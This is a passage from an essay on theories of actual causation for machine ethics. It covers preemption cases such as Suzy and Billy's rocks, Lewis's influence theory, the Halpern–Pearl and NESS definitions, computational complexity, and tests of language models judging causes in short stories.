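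When both of them throw, Suzy's rock hitting the bottle still depends on her throw, but the shattering no longer depends on her rock hitting it. If we set SH to 0 and leave ST at 1, BH changes to 1 and the bottle shatters anyway. The shattering doesn't depend on any earlier point in her rock's flight either. Adding more events to the chain doesn't help, because Billy's rock fails to hit the bottle only because the bottle has already shattered, so there is no moment after the backup has failed and before the outcome has happened.

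Lewis's repair is sensitive to details that seem irrelevant to what A did. Suppose B keeps his gun raised, ready to shoot if A misses. If A's bullet had vanished, B would have killed the dictator, so the death no longer depends on the bullet. Under Lewis's repair, A is then no longer a cause, even though she has done exactly what she did before.

The repair also depends on how the programmer writes the model. If we leave out the bullet and write D = FA or FB, the equations for the assassins have the same form as the equations for the rocks, and the chain from A disappears.

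Chains don't solve the factory cases either. In the sequential version, if the speaker factory's wastewater had never reached the lake, the medicine factory's wastewater would have stopped the water supply a few hours later. In the simultaneous version, it would have stopped the supply immediately.

In 1986 Lewis tried another repair, called *quasi-dependence*. If Suzy threw the same rock at the same bottle with Billy absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the broken glass is practically the same with or without Billy, so if it is causal in one case, it should be causal in the other. Quasi-dependence doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because his rock never hits an intact bottle and so his process is incomplete.

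Lewis gave up quasi-dependence because of a military example. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same time, and the soldiers advance. The soldiers know that they must obey the senior officer if orders conflict, so Lewis says they advance because of the major's order. But as far as we know, the sergeant's order goes through the same steps in their heads as it would if he had shouted alone, in which case quasi-dependence counts his order as a cause too. This is called *trumping*, because one order takes priority without interrupting the process that the other started.

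### Describing the outcome more finely

A simpler reply is that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later, and the glass would have flown off in slightly different directions. We can model this by replacing BS with a variable for whether the bottle shatters at exactly the moment Suzy's rock arrives. Its equation is SH. The variable changes to 0 without Suzy's throw and stays at 1 without Billy's, so the but-for test now gives the right answer for both.

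The counterfactual test requires some precision about outcomes. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was hanged, but he would have died sooner or later anyway. If the outcome is only that Kelly dies at some time, then under the test nothing that kills him causes it. Lewis accepts the obvious reply in this case, which is that Kelly would have died a different death without the hanging.

There is also evidence that people think about outcomes this way. *A question of detail* (2021) proposes that everyday causal questions are about events "as and how" they actually happened. It finds that people's choice of cause in preemption cases matched counterfactuals about the specific event, and that the two differed only when the counterfactuals were less specific.

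Lewis has two objections to making this a general policy. One is that we usually allow that the same event could have happened a little later or differently. His example, which Collins reports, is a seminar talk that is postponed rather than cancelled. It seems like cheating to say that the shattering could have been slightly delayed, and also that a slight delay would have made it a different event.

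L. A. Paul avoids this problem by proposing that E depends on C if, without C, E would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later than it did. Suzy's throw is then a cause because it hastened the shattering, and we needn't decide whether a later shattering would have been the same event.

Lewis's other objection is that very finely described events have too many causes. Suppose a poison works more slowly on a full stomach. A victim who eats dinner before taking it dies later and more painfully, so that exact death depends on the dinner, but we would not normally say that dinner killed him. Similarly, a distant planet and Billy's rock each have a tiny gravitational effect on Suzy's rock, so the shattering, described finely enough, depends on both.

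Lewis replies that we can neglect tiny differences, just as we can call a box empty when it has some dust in it. But if Suzy and Billy throw almost identical rocks at almost the same time, Suzy's throw makes only a tiny difference too. Lewis then has to say that her throw makes a bigger difference than Billy's, which turns causation into a matter of degree. And dinner's effect on the poison may not be tiny.

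Paul's rule excludes the dinner as a cause because it delays the death. Lewis thinks this is arbitrary and wants to count delays as well. There is a case for treating delaying and hastening differently when judging harm. If delaying an event counts as causing it, a doctor who gives a dying patient another month is a cause of the patient's death. Still, Paul's rule admits many trivial causes, such as anyone who helped Suzy get to the bottle a second earlier.

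Finer descriptions clarify the sequential factory case. If the speaker factory had not operated, the villagers would have had water for a few more hours, so its production caused them to go without water during those hours, which is a real harm. It is harder to say that the speaker factory caused their lack of water in the evening, when the medicine factory's wastewater alone would have left them without any.

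In the simultaneous version, the lake would have been half as polluted with only one of the factories, but the villagers would have lost their water at the same time. Under the test, each factory is a cause of the lake's reaching that level of pollution, but still not of anyone's going without water.

More generally, this reply fails if the backup would have produced the same outcome at the same time and in the same way. Engineers sometimes build such backups, giving a machine a second controller so that it will carry on exactly as before if the first one fails.

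### Causation as influence

Lewis's final theory looks at small changes to the cause as well as to the effect. He calls a very finely described version of an event, or a very similar alternative to it, an *alteration*. For two distinct events C and E that both happened:

C influences E if there is a substantial range of different, not-too-distant alterations of C (C₁, C₂, …) and a range of alterations of E (E₁, E₂, …), at least some of which differ, such that if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred, if C₂ had, E₂ would have, and so on.

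The plain test depends only on whether E would have happened without C. Influence also covers how the timing and manner of E vary with the timing and manner of C. On the influence account, C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E.

If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had thrown it a little sooner or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have left the shattering almost exactly as it was. Similarly, if the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but if the sergeant had shouted it, they would still have advanced.

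Influence also seems to give the expected results for the factories. In the sequential version, starting the speaker factory slightly earlier or later would have changed when the villagers lost their water, while small changes to the medicine factory's starting time would have made no difference. In the simultaneous version, starting either factory earlier would have stopped the water supply earlier, so both have some influence. Starting only one of them later would have made no difference, because the other would have started on time.

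These results depend on which alterations are "not too distant". If Billy's rock arrives a tenth of a second after Suzy's, it would have broken the bottle had he thrown it a fifth of a second sooner. Lewis has to exclude that change while allowing similar changes to Suzy's throw, but he gives no measure of distance that would do this, and a program would need one. *Avoiding Late Preemption with the Right Kind of Influence* argues that late preemption remains a problem for Lewis's theory, and that causing something takes more than having influence over it.

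Some causes also have no range of alterations. Collins describes a world where the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell at six. If Merlin could have cast other spells, he influences what the prince becomes. But if he could cast only that spell, and only at noon, he has no influence, even though he still turns the prince into a frog.

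This is a serious problem for machine ethics because machines often choose from a short list of actions. For example, the trolley driver's lever has two positions, and pulling it slightly harder doesn't change who dies.

Influence doesn't get rid of spurious causes either. The dinner still affects when and how the poisoned man dies. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but most people would say it caused the delay, not the fire.

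Lewis still needs chains of influence. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, finds that he is going to do so, and leaves him alone. If he had been going to do anything else, she would have taken control. Any change to Jones's initial brain state would have led to the same behaviour, so that state has no direct influence on what he does. Lewis finds an intermediate stage, after the neuroscientist has decided not to intervene, and traces a chain from the initial state through that stage to the behaviour.

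Frankfurt concludes that Jones can be responsible for what he did even though it would have happened anyway. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, accepts that the influence theory gives a good result for Suzy's throw, but uses Frankfurt-style cases to argue against the theory.

### Northcott's defence of plain dependence

All these repairs assume that Suzy's throw caused the shattering. Northcott (2021) denies this in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*. He thinks causation simply is counterfactual dependence, and that our judgement about cases like Suzy's resembles an optical illusion.

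His main reason is that dependence makes causal knowledge useful. Controlled experiments measure the difference that one factor makes when everything else stays the same, and we can use their results to learn what we could change by intervening. More complicated definitions, including one Northcott mentions that takes three pages to state, fit our intuitions better but are less reliable guides to intervention.

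He also argues that intuition is inconsistent. He gave people five short stories in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. They rated their agreement that the event caused, enabled or prevented the outcome, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Each sample had about 40 people, and every average differed significantly from the neutral score of 4.

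| Story | Backup | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite shatters a window | A second meteorite, just behind | 2.24 |
| A hotel guest returns a drinks coupon, which the receptionist gives to a new guest | The receptionist has plenty more | 5.59 |
| A fielder catches a baseball heading towards the moon | Gravity | 5.80 |
| A small country starts a war | Its larger neighbour was about to invade | 5.02 |
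| Thunder ends a football match that a professional is winning against a 16-year-old | He needed only one more goal | 4.62 |

Respondents agreed that the meteorite broke the window, but tended to disagree in the other four cases. The hotel coupon case is also a problem for Lewis's account, which uses chains of dependence. The new guest's free drink depends on his having the coupon, which depends on the first guest's returning it. These form a chain, but people don't think the first guest enabled him to get the drink.

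Northcott suggests that we habitually treat an event as a cause if it would normally produce the effect. This habit usually works because overdetermination is rare. It misleads us about the meteorite, but we overcome it when a story makes the outcome seem inevitable. In preliminary experiments, he found that switching between causing and preventing changed ratings by almost 2.5 points. Physical contact and the choice between "cause" and "enable" had smaller effects.

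The survey shows that people don't always treat a preempting event as a cause, but it doesn't show which of their judgements are mistaken. Northcott acknowledges that the results are equally consistent with people being right about the meteorite and wrong about the other four stories. He rejects that reading because he thinks it fits no satisfactory wider theory, so his case rests mostly on the argument from science. Some of the stories are also poor matches for the meteorite. The baseball was never going to reach the moon, so it is natural to say the fielder had nothing to prevent.

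Northcott considers two vandals who throw bricks at a window, one just ahead of the other. On his theory, the first brick doesn't cause the window to break, although the vandal who threw it seems morally responsible. He replies that responsibility also depends on other things, such as intentions and whether the act was risky. That is true, but a program that assigns blame only for outcomes an agent caused would blame nobody for the broken window or for the villagers' lack of water.

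Plain dependence is more useful for deciding what to do next. It correctly implies that shutting down one factory will not restore the water while the other is still polluting the lake. An agent choosing whether to shut one down needs to know this, even if it doesn't help determine who owes the villagers compensation.

Beckers defends a connection between causation and dependence differently, by simplifying the model. In the bottle case, he removes the link from Billy's hit to the shattering. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, but otherwise it may or may not shatter. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause, because without it the bottle *might* have survived. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it no longer has any route to the shattering. Beckers has rules for which links we may remove. He says that his definition vindicates the idea that causation is counterfactual dependence,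 provided we take a very broad view of what might have happened.

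## Choosing a replacement for the but-for test

The best-known replacement for the but-for test modifies it by letting us hold some of the actual facts fixed. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it, and Halpern and Pass build on this version because it is the easiest to state and use.

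### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Let X stand for one or more variables. In a given causal model, the actual values of X are a cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

1. *Occurrence.* X has those values, and the outcome happens.
2. *Dependence.* There is a set W of other variables such that, if we give X different values and hold everything in W at its actual value, the outcome does not happen.
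3. *Minimality.* No smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

If W is empty, the dependence condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is still a cause. The minimality condition excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

In the bottle case, we change ST, Suzy's throw, to 0 and hold BH, Billy's hit, at its actual value of 0. Neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't pass this test, because without it Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whatever other facts we hold fixed. For the bottle to survive, we would have to hold SH, Suzy's hit, at 0, but its actual value is 1.

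The more permissive 2001 version let us show that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that Billy had not thrown, although he did. But it also let us imagine that Suzy had not thrown, which threatened to make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl added a condition to exclude his throw. They strengthened that condition in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. In 2015 Halpern dropped it by allowing variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. He reasons that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

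The definition also removes a weakness of Lewis's chains, which identified the right assassin only if the model included A's bullet in mid-air. If we hold B's shot at 0 and A does not take aim, the dictator lives. This holds whether or not the model includes the bullet, and whether or not B keeps his gun raised in case A misses.

Some details still matter. For the factory that starts first, the equation N = S or (M and T) does not show whose wastewater disabled the drinking-water plant. We need two more variables, DS for "speaker wastewater disables the plant" and DM for "medicine wastewater disables the plant":

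- DS = S
- DM = M and T and not DS
- N = DS or DM

Here DS is 1 and DM is 0. If we hold DM at 0 and change S to 0, the villagers have water, so the speaker factory is a cause. The medicine factory is not a cause, for the same reason that Billy is not.

When the factories start together, the original equation is enough, and S, M and T are all 1. Changing any one of them still leaves the villagers without water, even if we hold the others at 1. Changing S and M together restores the water, as does changing S and T together, so these two pairs are the causes. Each factory, and the fault at the treatment plant, is only part of a cause. Under the two older versions, each would be a cause by itself, because we could imagine the other factory closed.

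Halpern remarks that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. A program therefore has to count parts as well as complete causes. If it checked only whether "the speaker factory operated" was a complete cause, it would count neither factory as a cause. Counting parts doesn't bring back the problem with testing pairs, which grouped B with A. A's taking aim meets the dependence condition alone, so the pair is not minimal.

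### Impossible situations and disputed facts

We showed that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that she did not throw, that Billy threw accurately at an intact bottle, and that his rock did not hit it. The model's equation for BH rules out this combination. Sarmiento and colleagues object that an inquiry into what caused a harm should stick to the facts, and they quote Halpern, who admitted in 2018 that he is "sort of violating the way the world works". He added that he had tried many other definitions.

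One reply is that every intervention overrides an equation, including the one in the but-for test. Halpern and Pass concede that holding facts fixed looks ad hoc at first, but argue that we need it to study one causal route at a time. In their example, an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. If we change the applicant's gender but hold fixed the lender's view of the applicant's reliability, we isolate gender's effect through salary.

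Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give a case where considering an impossible situation helps identify a cause. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not. This situation is impossible under the bank's rules, because a man with bad credit would always fail the check, but considering it reveals discrimination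 that the but-for test misses.

Sarmiento and colleagues also object that definitions of this kind differ on which facts we may hold fixed, and they liken the choice to a policy decision. The objection has some force, since Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right and settles for showing that his is useful. But choosing one definition for all cases is different from adjusting the causal verdict according to who should be held liable.

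Halpern and Pass take the idea beyond causal models. In their version, A is a cause of B if:

1. A and B are both true;
2. there is some true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false;
3. no logically stronger statement than A would do in its place.

This works with any account of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and ones that allow backtracking. A and B can also be statements that the original definition cannot handle, such as "one factory or the other operated" or claims about what someone believed. The claims about belief could help in judging an agent that acted on a false belief.

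In this version, we have to restrict C to simple facts, such as the values of one or more variables. Otherwise, C could be "either Billy threw or the bottle survived", which is true because Billy threw. If he had not thrown and C were still true, the bottle would have survived, so his throw would meet the second condition. The same construction works for any two true statements.

Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, show that Halpern's definition does not need interventions as a basic notion. They describe a possible situation by its facts and causal rules, and treat it as closer to the actual situation the more of these the two share. Lewis's small miracle then becomes a minimal change to the rules. This answers a worry about interventions, but the objection to impossible situations remains,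 because the imagined situation still breaks one of the actual rules.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985 because the but-for test failed in some injury cases. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition caused an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual earlier conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition.

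When the factories start together, the speaker factory's operation is enough to cut off the water. The medicine factory's operation and the broken treatment plant are also enough together, though neither would have been enough alone. All three conditions pass the test, and each is a cause in its own right, not just part of one.

The test needs a careful definition of "enough". Wright requires every condition in the relevant causal law to actually hold. Billy's accurate throw at a bottle is not enough on its own to break it, because the bottle must also still be intact when the rock arrives. Sufficiency must also run from causes to effects. Otherwise, a low reading on a reliable barometer would count as a cause of the storm, because it guarantees that the pressure has fallen.

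Sarmiento and colleagues turn the test into rules for their action language. To find the direct causes of something that is true at a given time, a program proceeds as follows:

- For a simple fact, find the event that made it true. The fact must have been false when the event happened and must have stayed true ever since.
- For "p and q", collect the direct causes of p and those of q.
- For "p or q", collect the direct causes of whichever alternatives actually hold.

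If one of these events was automatic, the program finds the causes of the conditions that triggered it, and repeats this until it reaches the agents' actions or conditions that held at the start.

In the simultaneous case, the villagers lost their water at time 3 because the drinking-water plant failed at time 2. It failed because of the discharge at time 1, which either factory's wastewater could have triggered. Wastewater from both was present, so the trace leads to both factories at time 0 and to the treatment plant, which was already broken. In the sequential case, only the speaker factory's wastewater was present when the discharge happened. The pollution was already above the threshold when the medicine factory's wastewater arrived, so the new wastewater did not make anything true that had been false.

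Another of their examples, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, shows how the rules treat timing. A circuit delivers a shock to a person if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Switch 1 starts closed. At time 0, one agent opens switch 1 and another closes switch 2. At time 1, a third agent closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the power. Under the rules, the causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. Switch 1 is not among the causes, though an earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski would count the fact that it started closed.

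Sarmiento and colleagues considered not counting switch 3 as a cause, because switch 2 was closed before it. They decided that this would confuse causation with responsibility. Wright divides a liability case into three inquiries: whether the defendant's conduct was of a kind that can create liability, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or remove the defendant's liability. Only the second is purely factual. The agent at switch 3 may deserve less blame because they acted later, but that question belongs to the third inquiry.

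This separation is the main attraction of NESS for an ethical supervisor, which can change its moral rules without recalculating what caused what. The test still uses a counterfactual to check that an event was necessary, since the program removes the event from the set and calculates whether the remaining events would have produced the same fact. But this takes only one step of calculation from an actual state, and the program never has to simulate Billy's rock failing to hit a bottle in its path.

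### Tracing causes and working out what an act prevented

The 2015 system by Berreby and colleagues also traces what actually happened. It uses the event calculus, a logic for working out which events make which facts true, and when. A fact is a consequence of an event if the event happened, normally has that effect, and the fact held at the next moment. An event is a consequence of a fact if the fact held, the event required it, and the event happened. The system follows these links from an action to its distant effects.

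Their rules easily handle the scenario where Billy stands by in case Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw led to the shattering and he never threw, so no chain connects him to it. If both throw, Billy's rock never hits an intact bottle, so again no chain connects him to the shattering.

But the rules give the wrong result for the factory that starts later. When its wastewater reaches the lake, the pollution is already above the threshold and stays there. The rules do not require the pollution to have been below the threshold first, so they count the high pollution as a consequence of the later discharge. The links between consequences also have no times attached, so a program can join this link to the plant failure hours earlier and count the later factory as a cause of something that happened before it opened. Sarmiento's group, which continued this work, avoids the mistake by recording only the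 changes an event made.

Prevention is harder to trace because the prevented event never happens. Berreby and colleagues say that one event prevents another if:

1. it ends a fact that the other event needed, directly or through a chain of intermediate steps;
2. everything else that the other event needed is in place;
3. the other event does not happen.

Throwing the switch diverts the train from the main track, where the five workmen are, so the agent prevents their deaths. To establish this, the program needs a separate set of rules about hypothetical consequences, because the train never ran along the rest of the main track. Berreby and colleagues avoid counterfactuals when defining causes but use them here. They write that requiring everything else to be in place guarantees that the event would otherwise have happened.

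It doesn't guarantee this when there is a backup. Suppose a signalman is ready to divert the train if the agent does not. The agent's act still meets all three conditions, although the five would have lived without it. Perhaps that is acceptable, since we also credit Suzy with breaking the bottle. The result is worse if someone pulls the workmen off the track just as the agent throws the switch. Each rescuer removes something the crash needed, so each act makes the other fail the second condition. Under the rules, neither rescuer prevented the deaths, which is the same mistake the but-for test makes about simultaneous causes.

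### Simplifying the model

Beckers avoids impossible situations by deleting links from the model instead of holding facts fixed. He counts one event as a cause of another if, in some permitted simplification of the model, the second might not have happened without the first. A simplification is permitted only if each deletion disconnects two variables completely and the remaining links still guarantee what actually happened.

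These rules let us delete the link from Billy's hit to the shattering, because Suzy's hit alone guarantees that the bottle shatters. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a cause. We may not delete the link from Suzy's hit to Billy's hit, because Billy's throw alone does not guarantee that his rock failed to hit the bottle. We also may not delete only the direct link from Suzy's hit to the shattering, because the two would still be connected through Billy's hit. No permitted simplification makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

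When the factories start together, we can delete the link from the medicine factory to the water supply, since the speaker factory is enough to guarantee the loss of water. The villagers might then have had water without the speaker factory. If we instead delete the speaker factory's link, the loss depends on the medicine factory and on the broken treatment plant. Each is a cause by itself, as under NESS.

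Beckers complains that others have debated at length how to ignore a backup but have hardly discussed why anyone would want to ignore one. He answers that causal claims help us learn and communicate the structure of a model. A detailed model may be wrong, and a simplified one is compatible with more of what we might observe. If we learn that Suzy's throw caused the shattering, we learn that throwing is connected to shattering, even if we are unsure about Billy.

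His definition also corrects a mistake in his earlier one. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Under the earlier definition, her failure to throw became a cause of the shattering once the model included a variable for whether she aims accurately, but under the new definition it is never a cause.

However, in the full model, the bottle would certainly have shattered even without Suzy's throw. The claim that it might have survived is true only if we pretend to know less than we do. Someone who dislikes Halpern's impossible situations may think this is little better.

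This is how the definitions compare, using the more detailed equations for the bottle and for the factories that start at different times:

| Act | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS in the action language | 2015 event calculus | Simplified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy throws | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Speaker factory starts first | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
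| Medicine factory starts later | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Either factory, when they start together | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

### Can intuitions choose between definitions?

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, doubts that comparing definitions by these verdicts can settle much. He criticizes Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have published seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers and divide them into three types. Roughly, a counterfactual definition tests whether the effect disappears when the cause is removed. A regularity definition requires a minimal set of actual conditions that was enough for the effect, as NESS does. A "factual difference-making" definition leaves open whether either event happened, then tests whether the effect follows when the cause is added.

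Their latest definition is factual. To apply it to factories that start together, we forget whether either factory operated and whether the villagers have water. If we then add that the speaker factory operated, the equation implies that the villagers have no water. This makes the factory a cause without our ever supposing that it stayed closed.

Beckers proves that this definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther had presented as a regularity theory. He also gives a counterfactual version, in which we suppose that the cause did not happen and check that the remaining information no longer guarantees the effect, and proves that it is equivalent too. The three definitions therefore give the same verdict in every model. Beckers grants that definitions with the same verdicts may still differ about what is fundamental, but says it is up to Andreas and Günther to explain what the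 difference is and why it should matter, since they argue for their theory mainly from its verdicts. His result also weakens the case for choosing NESS merely because it belongs to the regularity family.

His other criticism concerns two stories. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while his supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the sequel, a trainee surgeon operates on the victim and saves their life, while her supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The stories have the same structure, and each trainee seems to have caused the outcome.

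The latest definition by Andreas and Günther treats the two trainees differently because it lets us forget a fact, such as the supervisor's intention, only if that fact is deviant, for example because it violates a moral norm. Planning to shoot someone is deviant, so we may forget the supervisor's plan, and the trainee's shot caused the death. A supervising surgeon ought to be ready to save the patient, so we may not forget that intention, and the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, both trainees are causes because we can hold fixed in both stories that the supervisor did nothing.

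Andreas and Günther used to rely on structure alone to distinguish such backup cases from switching cases, where an act changes only the route to an outcome, but they now rely on deviance. Beckers argues that intuitions cannot serve as fixed data when their own defenders have revised them. The deviance condition has another drawback for machine ethics, because the program would need moral judgements before it could work out what an act caused. Halpern's three basic conditions do not refer to normality, but he has also proposed an optional condition that does, and it raises the same difficulty if the norms are moral.

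### How hard the calculation is

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition requires only that the dependence appear when some set of facts is held fixed, so a program may have to try every set. With 20 other variables there are about a million sets, and with 50 there are about a quadrillion. Trying every set is easy in a six-variable model of the trolley problem, but the log of an AI agent may contain hundreds of steps.

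Cleverer methods help in many cases, but probably not in all. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that deciding whether something is a cause under the 2001 definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem just as hard. They also show that the 2005 revision moved the problem into a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Lower complexity was one of Halpern's reasons for the 2015 version.

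Deciding causation is much easier in some models. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) covers the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine into a system failure. For these, deciding causation takes polynomial time under the modified definition, so the work grows manageably with the size of the tree, but it remains NP-complete under both older versions.

In a tree that contains only "and" and "or", repairing one component can never make another fail. Holding other failures fixed can therefore only stop a repair from preventing the outcome, so there is no need to search for facts to hold fixed. The equation for the simultaneous factories has this form. But such a tree can't represent preemption, which is where we do need to hold facts fixed. Preemption requires a "not", because Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not.

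For other models, a program can look for an approximate answer. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) point out in *Searching for Actual Causes* that exact methods work only when every variable has two values and somebody has written down all the equations. Their basic algorithm needs only a way to test whether a change prevents the outcome, such as a simulator, and a score for how close each change comes to preventing it. It tries small changes and extends the most promising ones. It need not extend a cause once it finds one, because the minimality condition rules out any larger set that contains it. Keeping more candidates makes the search slower but more thorough. The algorithm also handles chance and variables with many values, but somebody has to design the score for each new kind of problem.

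Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. They randomly pick possible causes and sets of facts to hold fixed, using weights that the user chooses, and measure how often and how strongly the outcome depends on the cause. This gives a score instead of a yes or no. The score agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on small models, and the method still worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause. However, if the dependence appears only when very few of the possible sets are held fixed, sampling can miss those sets, and in the worst case finding them takes as much computation as an exhaustive search.

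The weights can also reflect how unusual the circumstances were, which a yes-or-no definition ignores. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. In another, the person drops the match two hundred feet away, but it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts the fire there. Dropping the match is a cause in both, but a user can give little weight to freak circumstances like the squirrel, so the distant match gets a lower score. The complaint about policy decisions applies more seriously to the choice of weights than to Halpern's definition, because users may choose different weights for different cases.

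### Language models as judges of causes

All these methods start from a formal model, but accidents and crimes are usually described in ordinary language. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could judge causes in short stories with help from the Halpern–Pearl definition.

The researchers began with 187 stories from an existing test, where the correct answer is the one most people gave in earlier experiments. They removed unsuitable stories, leaving 133. They made 30 more by changing which event the question was about, and had GPT-4o rewrite the results in new settings, for a total of 1,093. In a typical story, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets one. Kate, who works in another department and has no such duty, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks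 down. The question is whether the machine broke down because Kate didn't oil it, and the correct answer is yes.

In their procedure, the language model first lists the events in order. It then judges whether each event was a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and whether it was intentional or violated a norm. Finally, a fixed set of rules combines these judgements into a yes-or-no answer.

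| Model | Correct without the procedure | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.8% |

Always answering yes would have scored 53.8%. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%, which is low partly because the majority view counts as correct even where opinion was almost evenly divided. These models are several generations old, so their scores are little guide to what a language model can do in late 2026, but the effect of the procedure is more informative.

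The formal definition seems to have contributed less than the rules. GPT-4o scored 58.5% with the first two stages, slightly less than it had without any help, and reached 68.1% only when Zhang and colleagues added the final rules. They also analysed which intermediate judgements affected accuracy, and found that GPT-4, which had the highest score, relied heavily on whether an event was necessary for the outcome (the but-for test) and made little use of its own judgements under the Halpern–Pearl definition.

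The rules also reflect more than causation, because they come from research on how people judge causes, and people are more likely to call something a cause if it was intentional or broke a norm. When several events happen together and each would have been enough to produce the outcome, the rules count only the one with the greatest responsibility. If the two factories start together and only one has permission to discharge its wastewater, the factory without permission could count as the only cause, contrary to every definition in the comparison above. This may accurately predict what people would say, but an ethical supervisor that used these judgments to assign blame would count the missing permission twice, once in deciding what caused the harm and again in deciding who was at fault.

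Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models should not identify causes unaided and that a formal component should handle more of that task. It would be sensible for the language model to turn the story into events and equations, which a person can check, and for an ordinary program to apply the definition. In their tests, the models correctly identified more than 94% of the possible causes. Writing the equations is harder, and their tests did not cover it.

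### Matching the definition to the use

For a supervisor that already uses an action language, the NESS rules seem the best choice. They give the usual judgements in both factory cases, follow the order of events, and trace outcomes back to particular agents' actions. They also keep moral norms out of the causal inquiry. But they assume a deterministic world that moves in discrete steps, and they require a list of every event with its conditions and effects.

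The modified Halpern–Pearl definition suits problems already described with equations, especially if the moral question is about the path from cause to effect, as with Alice's loan. It also has the most software, both exact and approximate. However, the modeller has to include variables such as Billy's hit, and the program has to count parts of causes.

Beckers's definition is the natural choice when the facts leave open what would have happened, as with an untreated patient who might have recovered, because he designed it for models with more than one possible result. Halpern and Pass's work is more useful for questions about the effects of a belief. There is less reason to use the event-calculus rules for causes now that the NESS rules correct their mistake about late arrivals. The event-calculus account of prevention remains useful, though, because a supervisor has to credit agents with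 the harms they avert, and tracing actual events cannot show that an agent averted a harm.

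## Following consequences through chains and other agents' choices

Several events, some of which may be other people's decisions, often lie between an act and the outcome that matters. Tracing such a path is hard for two reasons. The but-for test counts remote conditions as causes, because most outcomes depend on many earlier events. Chains of dependence, which Lewis introduced to deal with backups, can connect an act to an outcome it made no difference to.

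*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a legal example of a remote condition. Someone lights a match aboard a ship and ignites some rum, the ship burns, the insurer loses heavily, and an insurance executive kills himself. Without the match, the executive would have lived, so lighting it was a cause of his death under both the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition. The philosopher Michael Moore uses cases like this to argue that causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain. *Graded Causation and Defaults* gets a similar result by ranking situations according to how normal they are. The match could lead to the suicide only in very unusual circumstances. The insurer's loss required fewer unusual circumstances, so the match is a weaker cause of the suicide than of the loss.

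Lewis would count both equally as causes. He thinks we leave out the match because it is irrelevant to most conversations about the suicide. He may be right about conversation, but an ethical supervisor still needs a rule for deciding which of an event's many causes count against an agent.

### Chains that make no difference

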